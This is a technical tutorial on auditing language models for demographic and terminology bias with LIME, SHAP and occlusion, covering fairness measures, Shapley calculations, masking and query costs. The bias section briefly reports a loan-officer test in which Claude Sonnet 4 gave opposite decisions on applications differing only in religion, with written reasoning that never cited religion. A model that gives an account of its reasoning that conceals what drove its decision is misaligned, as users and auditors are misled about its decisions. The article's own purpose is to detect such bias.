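# Using LIME and SHAP to find demographic and terminology bias in language-model outputs

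## Bias in a model's answers and the idea of scoring words

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. On text, they give each input word an attribution score, a number for how much that word raised or lowered some measure of the output. Auditors of language models use these scores to look for words that change an answer when they should not, such as the name of a religion in a loan application or a politically loaded label in a question about immigration.

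A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page for developers, puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer words tend to be split. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, shows that "Chuck" is one token but "Mangione" splits into "Mang" and "ione". This affects word scoring because an uncommon surname that signals an ethnic group may reach the model in pieces, which spreads its influence over several scores.

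At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token before writing one. Attribution explains a single number, so the auditor has to pick one from the answer. This number, called the output measure, could be the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether to approve a loan.

### Group words and loaded words

Demographic bias is a systematic difference in outputs caused by the social group that the text signals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which language models acted as loan officers. Two applications had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its written reasoning never cited religion as a factor. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as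 outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. One pair proves little, but over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

A model shows terminology bias when its outputs differ systematically because of which competing term the prompt uses for the same thing. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of policy questions that differ only in their labels, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". If a model backs a stricter policy when the question says "illegal immigrants", its politics depend on the asker's vocabulary. This comparison is less clean than the loan example. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms are not always strict synonyms, since a contested label can also characterise what it names. Someone could therefore argue that a careful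 reader should answer the two questions slightly differently.

An identity term is a word, such as "Muslim" or "she", that names or directly signals a social group. A proxy is a word or feature that signals a group without naming it. First names are the standard example. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, ten people and four language models each identified the intended race from every first name. But the names also carried hints of social class, familiarity and whether the person was born in the country. An audit that swaps names changes all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects from the effect of race.

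A proxy can also be a style of writing. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial firms in the styles of older and younger, richer and poorer, and more and less educated writers, with instructions to keep every fact. The signal in these rewrites is spread across the grammar, vocabulary and politeness of the whole text, which is awkward for a method that scores individual words.

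### When a difference is unfair

So far "bias" has meant only that something in the prompt shifts the output. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word in this descriptive sense and treat each factor they detect as a candidate for audit, not as a finding of discrimination. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that analysing "bias" is normative, even when researchers don't acknowledge this, because it involves judging some behaviour good and some harmful. They want researchers to write down what the harm is, who suffers it and why it is harmful.

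These positions are compatible if the auditor separates measurement from judgement. An experiment can establish that the word "Muslim" lowers the probability of approval. To conclude that it should not, the auditor needs a separate argument from law, ethics or the purpose of the task, which attribution scores cannot provide.

A group word should sometimes change a model's answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that answers a question about it identically for both is wrong. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed, 32 rested on the assumption that groups should be treated the same. A model that ignored group words would do well on many of them.

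The wording of a text can have the same effect. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) study classifiers that flag toxic comments and compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People use only the first as an insult, so a good classifier should score the two differently.

A patient's sex should affect which diagnoses a doctor considers for abdominal pain, but it is irrelevant to many other complaints. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models then listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. Depending on the model, at least one diagnosis appeared on only one of the two lists in 58 to 78% of cases. Because sex should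 not matter in these cases, any difference it causes indicates bias. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, though, because the lists overlapped less when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random.

Another way is to ask experts about each pair. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, showed raters pairs of medical questions that differed in the patient's identity or other context, along with answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. The raters judged whether the ideal answers should differ and whether the actual answers showed bias. Health equity specialists said more often than physicians that the ideal answers should differ. If experts disagree about where a group word is relevant, an auditor can't determine its relevance from the data alone.

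### Individual unfairness and group disparity

Once the auditor has decided that the group should make no difference, they still have two quantities to measure, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Individual unfairness is how much a model's output for one text changes under a counterfactual swap, in which the auditor replaces one identity term, name or contested term with another. For example, Garg and colleagues describe a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely.

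The idea behind the measure goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which required that similar people receive similar treatment. Formally, a task-specific metric defines the distance between two people, and the distance between their outcomes may not exceed it. A swap test is the special case that treats two texts as identical if they differ only in a group word.

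Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, turn this into a score for a single text *x* that mentions group *g*:

$$IU(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f(x^{(g')}) \right|$$

Here *G* is the set of groups, *x*<sup>(g′)</sup> is the text after a swap to group *g′*, and *f* is the probability of the class the model predicted for the original text. Garg and colleagues take the absolute difference for each swap before averaging. The two formulas agree when there are two groups but can differ when there are three. For example, if the probability is 0.5 for a Christian, 0.7 for a Muslim and 0.3 for a Jew, the formula above gives zero for the Christian text because the two shifts cancel, while the version of Garg and colleagues gives 0.2.

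Group disparity is the difference between groups in an average result, such as the approval rate or the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that a classifier flags as toxic). Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues add up each group's distance from the mean of all groups:

$$Disp = \sum_{g \in G} \left| m_g - \bar{m} \right|$$

where *m<sub>g</sub>* is the result for group *g*. For two groups this is just the gap between them. No swap enters into it. The comparison is between the texts that the groups actually send, with all their other differences.

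An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two models each decide on 200 loan applications, 100 from Christians and 100 from Muslims. The two groups match in income, debt and type of loan, but 20 of the Christians and 60 of the Muslims live in a district with a poor repayment record.

| | Christians approved | Muslims approved | Decisions that flip under a swap | Average individual unfairness | Group disparity |
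|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 200 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 | 0.40 | 0 |

Model A refuses everyone from the poor district and approves everyone else. It ignores religion, so swapping the religious term changes nothing, yet Muslims get half as many loans because the district acts as a proxy for religion. Model B ignores the district. In each religious group, 50 applicants ask for a home loan and 50 for a car loan. The model approves 40 home loans and 20 car loans for Christians, and 20 home loans and 40 car loans for Muslims. Each group gets 60 loans, but 80 applicants would have received a different answer under the other religion.

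Dwork and colleagues proved that treating similar people similarly guarantees equal rates between groups only if the groups as a whole are close together on the metric for the task. This explains Model A, since the two groups are not close together if the metric counts district. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) similarly warns that a language model that ignores group words can show no effect when those words are swapped, which is a weaker standard than fairness between groups. In practice, users seldom state their group in a prompt anyway.

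One measure of bias can also improve while another worsens in real models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to detect hate speech, then tried to remove its racial bias by adding training examples with the group words swapped. Average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the gap in false positive rates between comments about black and white people rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points.

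Priest found that groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often a complaint won money, but two versions of the same complaint in different styles got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time. The writer's apparent group does not account for all of these flips. In the one system where Priest broke the variation down, effects of the group style that held up across both rewriting models explained an estimated 1.6% of the variation within a complaint. Most of the rest came from other sources, such as which model had done the rewriting and the order of the answer options. Flips after a group swap are therefore evidence about the group only if they happen more often than flips after rewordings that keep the group the same. Priest argues for reporting group gaps and individual instability separately, and the results for the two models in the table suggest why.

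### Where an auditor can look

An auditor can look for bias by scoring the words of the prompt, swapping words in the prompt and comparing the answers, or scanning the words of the answers. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP score the prompt's words by hiding them in many combinations and recording how the output measure changes, so the auditor does not have to guess beforehand which word matters. A counterfactual swap requires that guess but tests it directly. Scanning compares the vocabulary and emotional tone of answers about different groups. It can find differences that a yes-or-no decision would not reveal, such as reference letters that praise women for warmth and men for skill.

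Attribution gives a local explanation, which accounts for one output for one input. A global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) describes both as simple models that imitate the complicated one. A local explanation has to imitate it well only within a small distance of one input, while a global explanation has to do so across the whole region where people intend to use it. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives token attribution as its example of the local kind, and notes that research on language favours local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect.

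Bias, as defined above, is systematic, so a claim of bias is a claim about the population. Simply averaging the scores for single answers won't always establish a pattern across groups. In Model B, the word "Muslim" would tend to count against applicants for home loans and in favour of applicants for car loans, so its average score could be near zero even though the word changes many decisions. In Model A, the same word would score zero in every file, even though the model turned down 60 of the 100 Muslims who applied.

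## How LIME and SHAP score the words of a prompt

LIME and SHAP run a model on many versions of a prompt, each with some words hidden, then calculate a score for each word from the outputs, using a regression or an average. Neither method needs the model's weights, so both work on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

A mask *z* is a list with one entry for each of the prompt's *d* words: 1 if the word stays, 0 if the auditor hides it. If *v*(*z*) is the output measure for the prompt under that mask, both methods approximate it by a sum:

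$$v(z) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

The number φ<sub>i</sub> is the attribution score of word *i*, and φ<sub>0</sub> is the predicted output when all words are removed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that LIME and five other methods give explanations of this form. The methods choose the numbers differently, so they can give the same word different scores for the same model.

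### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several fixed classes. To make a masked copy of a text, LIME draws at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the model on each copy and weights the copy by its closeness to the original:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

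*D* is the distance between the original text *x* and the masked copy, and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the distance grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. If every word occurs once and *k* of *d* words remain, this distance is 1 − √(*k*/*d*). It depends only on how many words are missing, so hiding "not" changes the distance as much as hiding "the" does.

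LIME then looks for the scores that minimise the weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i\right)^2$$

To keep the explanation readable, LIME gives at most *K* words a nonzero score. It picks them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their scores. A score of zero for "Muslim" can therefore mean either that the word had no effect or that *K* other words had larger effects.

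In one of the paper's demonstrations, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts it had not seen. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained one of its predictions, the high scores went to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The example shows why people wanted such a method, since nobody auditing the classifier by swapping words would have thought of swapping "Posting".

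A weighted sum can approximate the model poorly even for texts close to the original, especially if words affect the output mainly in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum predicts the model's outputs for the masked copies and showing the user the result. This check takes little computation because LIME has already collected those outputs.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

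SHAP borrows its scores from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players should share a payoff that they earned together. His answer was to give each player their average contribution. In a prompt, the words are the players. Imagine revealing the words one at a time in a random order and noting how far the output measure moves when word *i* appears. The Shapley value of the word is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

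$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

*N* is the set of all the words, and *S* is the set of words already visible when word *i* appears. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

In any single order, the movements add up to the whole distance from the output for the empty prompt to the output for the full one. Their averages must add up to the same distance:

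$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. The first is that a word missing from the original prompt gets no score. The second, consistency, is that if a word contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other words are visible, its score must not be lower in the first model. LIME's distance weights are a rule of thumb, and using them can produce scores that violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

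KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, gets Shapley values out of a regression like LIME's. It drops the limit on the number of words and replaces the distance weights. For a mask that leaves *k* of *d* words visible, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The denominator is zero for the full prompt and the empty prompt, so their weights are infinite and the sum must match both outputs exactly. In practice, the software imposes these two matches as constraints and fits the remaining masks. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes the problem in this constrained form.

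KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric. In a 20-word prompt, a mask that hides one word gets a weight of 0.05, as does a mask that hides all but one. A mask that hides ten words gets a weight of about one millionth. LIME gives nearly empty prompts very little weight, whereas KernelSHAP weights them as heavily as nearly complete ones. Part of a SHAP score therefore reflects how the model reacts to prompts of only one or two words, which few users would send.

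The regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes every mask. With a sample of masks, it gives estimates, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that these estimates have both bias and variance.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests a toxicity classifier on "My Muslim neighbour is loud" by removing "Muslim", "loud" or both. The toxicity score is 0.05 with neither word, 0.25 with only "Muslim", 0.15 with only "loud" and 0.55 with both.

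The words can be revealed in two orders. If "Muslim" comes first, it raises the toxicity by 0.20, from 0.05 to 0.25. If it comes second, it raises the toxicity by 0.40, from 0.15 to 0.55. Its score is the average of the two rises, 0.30. For "loud", the rises are 0.10 and 0.30, so its score is 0.20. The two scores add up to 0.50, the difference in toxicity between the full sentence and the one with neither word.

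KernelSHAP reaches the same numbers in a different way. Its constraints fix the starting value at 0.05 and the total of the two scores at 0.50. Separately, the words raise the toxicity by 0.20 and 0.10, which leaves 0.20 of the total. The two single-word masks have equal weights, so the best fit splits this remainder equally between the words.

Occlusion removes one word at a time from the full sentence. Removing "Muslim" lowers the toxicity by 0.40, and removing "loud" lowers it by 0.30. These scores add up to 0.70, which is more than the 0.50 to be explained.

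For LIME, suppose the weights are 1 for the full sentence, 0.5 for each sentence with one word hidden, and 0.1 for the sentence with both hidden. The best fit gives 0.36 to "Muslim" and 0.26 to "loud". Its starting value is −0.08, which is impossible as a toxicity score, but this has little effect on the fit because the error falls mainly on the sentence with both words hidden, which has the least weight.

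All of this disagreement comes from the 0.20 that appears only when both words are present. Shapley values give each word 0.10 of it, occlusion gives each word the full 0.20, and LIME with these weights gives each word 0.16. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, reported that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights credit such joint effects very differently.

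Double counting is a general feature of occlusion. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows this with two inputs that produce a value of 0 separately and 1 together. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2. Occlusion can also miss an effect entirely, which is probably worse for an audit. Suppose a prompt contains both "Muslim" and "mosque", and either word is enough to raise the toxicity from 0.05 to 0.55. Removing only one word leaves the toxicity at 0.55, so occlusion gives both words a score of zero. Shapley values divide the 0.50 increase equally, giving each word 0.25.

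### Swapping the group word

The auditor then replaces "Muslim" with "Christian". Suppose the toxicity is 0.08 with "Christian" alone and 0.20 with both "Christian" and "loud". The other two versions contain no group word, so their toxicity stays the same.

| | Shapley | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslim" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| "Christian" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fall in the group word's score | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
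| "loud" after "Muslim" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "loud" after "Christian" | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The swap lowers the toxicity of the full sentence from 0.55 to 0.20, a fall of 0.35. The Shapley value of the group word falls by only 0.26. The other 0.09 comes from "loud", whose score drops from 0.20 to 0.11 although the word appears in both sentences. Comparing only the scores of "Muslim" and "Christian" would therefore underestimate the effect of the group by about a quarter.

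This happens because Shapley values also take incomplete sentences into account. Swapping the group word changes the score by 0.35 when "loud" is visible, but by only 0.17 (from 0.08 to 0.25) when "loud" is hidden. The average of these two changes is 0.26, which is the gap between the Shapley values of the two group words. In a sentence where the other words reduce the effect of the swap, the same averaging would overstate that effect.

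Occlusion gives the 0.35 difference exactly, because it subtracts the same number, the toxicity score of "My neighbour is loud", from the score of each full sentence. The auditor could therefore have found the same difference just by running the two full sentences and subtracting their scores.

### Turning an answer into a number

The toxicity classifier returned a number, but with a language model the auditor has to choose how to measure the output. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) argues that any measure of a token's value depends on its purpose. In a bias audit, the choice of measure can determine whether a harmful effect is visible.

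LIME and SHAP are easiest to apply when the model answers in one word. Christoph Molnar's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. In his example, the model gives "No" a probability of about 36% when asked "Is this the Krusty Krab?" An auditor can explain that probability just like the output of any other classifier. If the auditor explains the probability of "yes" to a loan, a negative score means that the word lowered that probability and so counted against the applicant.

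Many tools use the logarithm of the probability instead. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is as large as a rise from 40% to 80%, so a word can get a high score for doubling the chance of an answer that the model would almost never give.

For longer answers, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the masked prompt makes it. If the answer consists of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>ℓ</sub>, the measure is their average log-probability:

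$$v(z) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\,(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, z)$$

The model doesn't generate new text, so chance doesn't affect the score. But every token counts equally, so in a long rejection letter the pleasantries may outweigh the few words that state the decision.

Both measures need the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. According to Molnar, GPT-5 and Claude return none, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the most likely tokens. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) works around this by using a second, open model to calculate how probable the closed model's answer is under each masked prompt. This takes less computation than generating new answers, but the scores then depend on how the open model processes the prompt. If the word "Muslim" affects only the closed model's answer, the method could miss that effect.

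The alternative is to use only the text of the answers. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares each new answer with the original by the cosine similarity of their word counts, giving rarer words more weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several subtler measures, including one that uses a separate model to judge whether one answer implies the other. On summaries and questions about a given text, some of these measures produced explanations close to those from log-probabilities.

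Similarity shows that an answer changed, but not whether it got better or worse. Suppose a model rejects a Muslim's loan application but approves it when the auditor hides the word "Muslim". It approves a Christian's application but rejects it when the auditor hides "Christian". If the old and new answers have a similarity of 0.4 in both cases, occlusion gives both words a score of 0.6, because it subtracts 0.4 from the original answer's similarity to itself, which is 1. If the auditor used the probability of approval instead of similarity, "Muslim" would get a negative score and "Christian" a positive one.

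Counting shared words can also misjudge how similar two outputs are in meaning. "We can approve this loan" and "We cannot approve this loan" differ by only one word but give opposite decisions, while two approvals phrased differently may share almost no words.

Naudot and colleagues also mention an automatic sentiment score, which does have a direction, from negative to positive. It suits questions about how warmly a model writes about someone, but it is a poor substitute for the decision itself because a model can refuse a loan in very friendly language.

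TokenSHAP's name is also not a reliable guide to what it computes. The paper describes drawing a subset's size at random and then its members, which does estimate Shapley values. Its pseudocode instead subtracts the average similarity for all sampled prompts without a word from the average for those with it. If every subset is equally likely to be sampled, the result is close to the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but gives all subsets the same weight. In a long prompt, almost all subsets contain about half the words, so the scores mostly describe prompts with about half their words missing. The pseudocode partly offsets this by always including the prompts that lack just one word.

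Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts, expecting these to get low scores. The original words outscored the inserted ones by 0.033 on average. Random scores produced a gap of 0.017 rather than the expected value of roughly zero, so the test was fairly noisy. Horovicz and Goldshmidt mention bias analysis only as future work.

### Answers that vary by chance

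Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so an answer can change after the auditor hides a word even if hiding the word did not cause the change.

Naudot and colleagues worked out that when a model's answers vary randomly, the Shapley values of the words need not add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty prompt. The calculation uses the output for each subset of words several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it, and these terms no longer cancel if the model generates a new answer each time. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it makes the scores add up again, but they then explain only one set of random draws and make the model look steadier than it is. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise, but the sum can still be off unless the averages are stored and reused.

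One experiment compared the standard Shapley calculation with three methods that need less computation. GPT-4.1 mini named the likely disease from lists of symptoms, and each symptom was scored by the similarity of the answers. As the lists grew longer, scores from stored answers agreed most steadily with the standard calculation. Agreement fluctuated for occlusion, and computing Shapley values within a sliding window of three symptoms fell between the two. The experiment used one model with little randomness in its answers, so the methods could perform worse in other settings.

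Testing for chance is a better way to deal with it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a word with one close in meaning and collect many answers to both the original and the changed prompt. The word's score is how much less answers to different prompts resemble each other than answers to the same prompt do. A significance test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a score that large.

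In one of their examples, a request for legal advice, the person's name strongly influenced the answer although it was irrelevant to the case, which an auditor would want to follow up. In another, a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Without the test, a reader couldn't tell this from a coloured map of word scores, because the map always has a darkest word, even when all the differences are noise.

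If each word of a 20-word prompt is tested at the usual 5% threshold, one will look significant by chance on average, even if no word matters. Word rankings also differed greatly across seven models, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to real differences between the models, but some of it could be noise, because the order of words with no detectable effect is nearly arbitrary. In their experiments, the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated when they sampled few answers and stabilized as they sampled more.

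In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) add a significance test to a version of LIME. They change or remove words in the prompt and measure how much the answer's meaning changes, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one answer's set of word meanings into the other's. They discard changes in the answer that chance could explain, weight each changed prompt by how close its meaning is to the original's, and then fit the usual weighted sum.

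Leaving out prompts whose answers stayed the same seems risky, because those prompts are evidence that the missing words don't matter. A regression fitted without them can exaggerate the effect of the words it scores. The Wasserstein distance, like similarity, also measures how far an answer moved but not in which direction.

### The text that masking leaves behind

Hiding "Muslim" in the example leaves a normal sentence, but hiding "loud" leaves the fragment "My Muslim neighbour is". Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIME-LLM* that a model trained on natural text gives unreliable outputs for such fragments, and that this adds noise to the scores.

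Mihaila and colleagues address this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace the hidden words in each mask with fluent text, leaving the visible words unchanged. Half of the replacements aim to preserve the classifier's original decision and half aim to reverse it. They then tested whether each method gave higher scores to the words that human annotators had marked as decisive than to the other words. On 50 hateful or offensive posts, LIME reached 0.34, the SHAP library's standard method for text 0.52, and the new method 0.63, where 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance.

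LIME's result is odd, since noise alone should push it towards 0.5, not below. Something else may have contributed, perhaps the treatment of positive and negative scores. Agreement with annotators is also a questionable goal when looking for bias. If a classifier flags a post because of the word "Muslim" but the annotators marked an insult, an explanation that correctly identifies "Muslim" would score poorly.

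Replacing a word also measures something different from deleting it. Deleting "Muslim" compares a Muslim neighbour with one whose religion the text doesn't mention, while replacing it with "Christian" compares two religions. The similar words that Rauba and colleagues use as replacements could include "Islamic", which would leave the group unchanged and might make a biased model look unbiased. An auditor who uses automatic replacements should read them.

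*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lets the hidden token take any value in the vocabulary instead of picking a single replacement. Similarly, Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP averages the output over everything the hidden inputs could have been, given the visible ones. That average is hard to compute, so KernelSHAP usually assumes that the inputs are independent of each other, even though words in a sentence are not.

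Dropping the assumption can give a proxy word a score even when it has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a text contains both "Muslim" and "mosque", and the output depends only on "Muslim". When "Muslim" is hidden and "mosque" is visible, a realistic filling will often be "Muslim" again. Revealing "mosque" therefore changes the average output, so the word receives a score. With independent fillings or plain deletion, "mosque" scores zero. The better method depends on whether the auditor wants to know which words the model uses or which words in the text indicate a demographic group.

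Grouping words reduces the number of broken sentences. At a minimum, the auditor should hide all the pieces of a surname together, so that "Mang" and "ione" get one score. The SHAP library's standard method for text sorts tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score, according to Monteiro Paes and colleagues. But if "Muslim" and "neighbour" are in the same cluster, the auditor can't tell which of them mattered.

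*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to whole sentences, on the grounds that masking single tokens breaks the syntax and adds noise when the model generates open-ended text. This would suit signals that run through a whole passage, such as dialect. It is less helpful for a single word that names a demographic group, because the word gets no score separate from its sentence.

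### The number of queries

A prompt of 20 words has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, subsets. At one query per second, an exact Shapley calculation for one answer would take about twelve days if the auditor stored every result. Without storage, it would take 20 times as many queries, by Naudot and colleagues' count. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models reading financial text, still lists computation as a notable limitation.

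All practical methods therefore use a fraction of the subsets. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) extends SHAP to answers of more than one token and samples only 2*p* + 1 subsets for a prompt of *p* tokens. In their version of LIME, Monteiro Paes and colleagues limit the number of masked prompts to a fixed multiple of the number of units, for example ten per word, and hide only a few words at a time.

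| Method | Masked prompts for 20 words |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 20 |
| Sampling in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* | 41 |
| Sliding window of three words, with stored answers (Naudot and colleagues) | at most 144 |
| LIME with ten prompts per word (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | 200 |
| LIME with the sample size in Ribeiro and colleagues' timing test | 5,000 |
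| Exact Shapley values, with stored answers | 1,048,576 |

These figures assume one answer per masked prompt. An auditor who draws 30 answers to each, to separate real effects from chance, needs 600 queries for occlusion and 150,000 for LIME at the larger sample size. The low query counts in the table also provide little data. Forty-one subsets give only about two observations for each of the 21 unknowns (20 scores and a starting value).

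Shortcuts can obscure a group word's influence in less obvious ways. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use a version of SHAP that varies only the words near the one it is scoring. If "Muslim" is in the first sentence and a reference to the same person's mosque is in the fifth, this version never hides both at once, so it has the same problem with duplicated signals as occlusion.

For long inputs, *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) scores whole documents first, then the sentences in the important documents, and then the words in the important sentences. To save time, it also checks whether a masked prompt produces an answer the model has already given, and generates a new one only if it doesn't. For questions about ten documents, the method cut the time per example from the standard calculation's 12 hours to less than an hour with a smaller model, and from 20 hours to about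 an hour with a larger one.

The savings come mostly from not scoring the parts of passages that score low as a whole. This is reasonable for finding the source of a fact, but it can miss the effect of an applicant's name in a job application. The name may be in a line of contact details that otherwise has no influence on the answer. If the name changes the decision only slightly, the line's score can fall below the threshold, and the name never gets a score of its own.

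## From one explained answer to a claim about the model

To support a claim of bias, auditors explain a model's answers to many prompts and combine the scores. One explanation is not enough because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature can matter to a model as a whole without mattering near a particular text, and vice versa.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) observe in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* that global explanations are rare for language models because inputs and outputs vary too much for one tool to cover. Combining scores from different prompts makes sense only if all the prompts share an output measure, such as the probability that the model answers "yes" to a loan request.

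### Ways to combine the scores

The auditor can average a word's signed scores or their absolute values. With text, most words are missing from most prompts, so the auditor must also choose whether to count a word's score as zero where it is missing or average only over the prompts that contain it.

These choices can change the result. Suppose an auditor explains the probability of approval for 1,000 loan applications. The word "the" raises it by 0.01 in every application. "Riverside", the name of a district, lowers it by 0.10 in 200 applications. "Muslim" raises it by 0.30 in 50 applications and lowers it by 0.30 in another 50. "Jain" occurs once and lowers it by 0.60.

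| | Signed mean, all texts | Mean absolute value, all texts | Mean absolute value, texts with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Riverside" | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "Muslim" | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "Jain" | −0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.60 |

Each column puts a different word at the top. "Muslim" comes last in the first column and first in the second.

Ribeiro and colleagues combine scores in order to choose which texts a person should read. Their procedure, SP-LIME, gives word *j* the importance

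$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|}$$

where φ<sub>ij</sub> is the word's score in text *i*. It then picks texts one at a time, always taking the text whose explanation adds the most importance in words that the earlier picks did not contain. The total importance covered is at least 63% of the best possible. The square root doesn't change the order of the words, so this ranking is the same as the one by mean absolute value over all texts.

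To test the procedure, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no expertise in machine learning which of two newsgroup classifiers would do better on new material. The classifier described earlier was 94% accurate on the original test data but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages. The other, trained on data without many of the misleading words, was 88.6% accurate on the test data and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. Each person saw six texts with six scored words each. People chose the better classifier more often when SP-LIME had picked the texts than when they were picked at random. A few explanations can therefore expose a flaw, at least one that involves words as common as "Posting".

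SP-LIME has to explain every text before it can choose which ones to show, so it saves reading time but no queries. The texts it picks are not a random sample, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how often a bias occurs. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) offers a later way to build a global explanation from many local ones.

*Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) tested the ranking behind SP-LIME by removing the highest-ranked words from each text and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On review sentences and newsgroup posts, this lowered the probability only slightly more than removing words at random. Averaging a word's scores over the texts that contain it worked better, probably because summing them gives common words such as "the" a high rank from many small scores.

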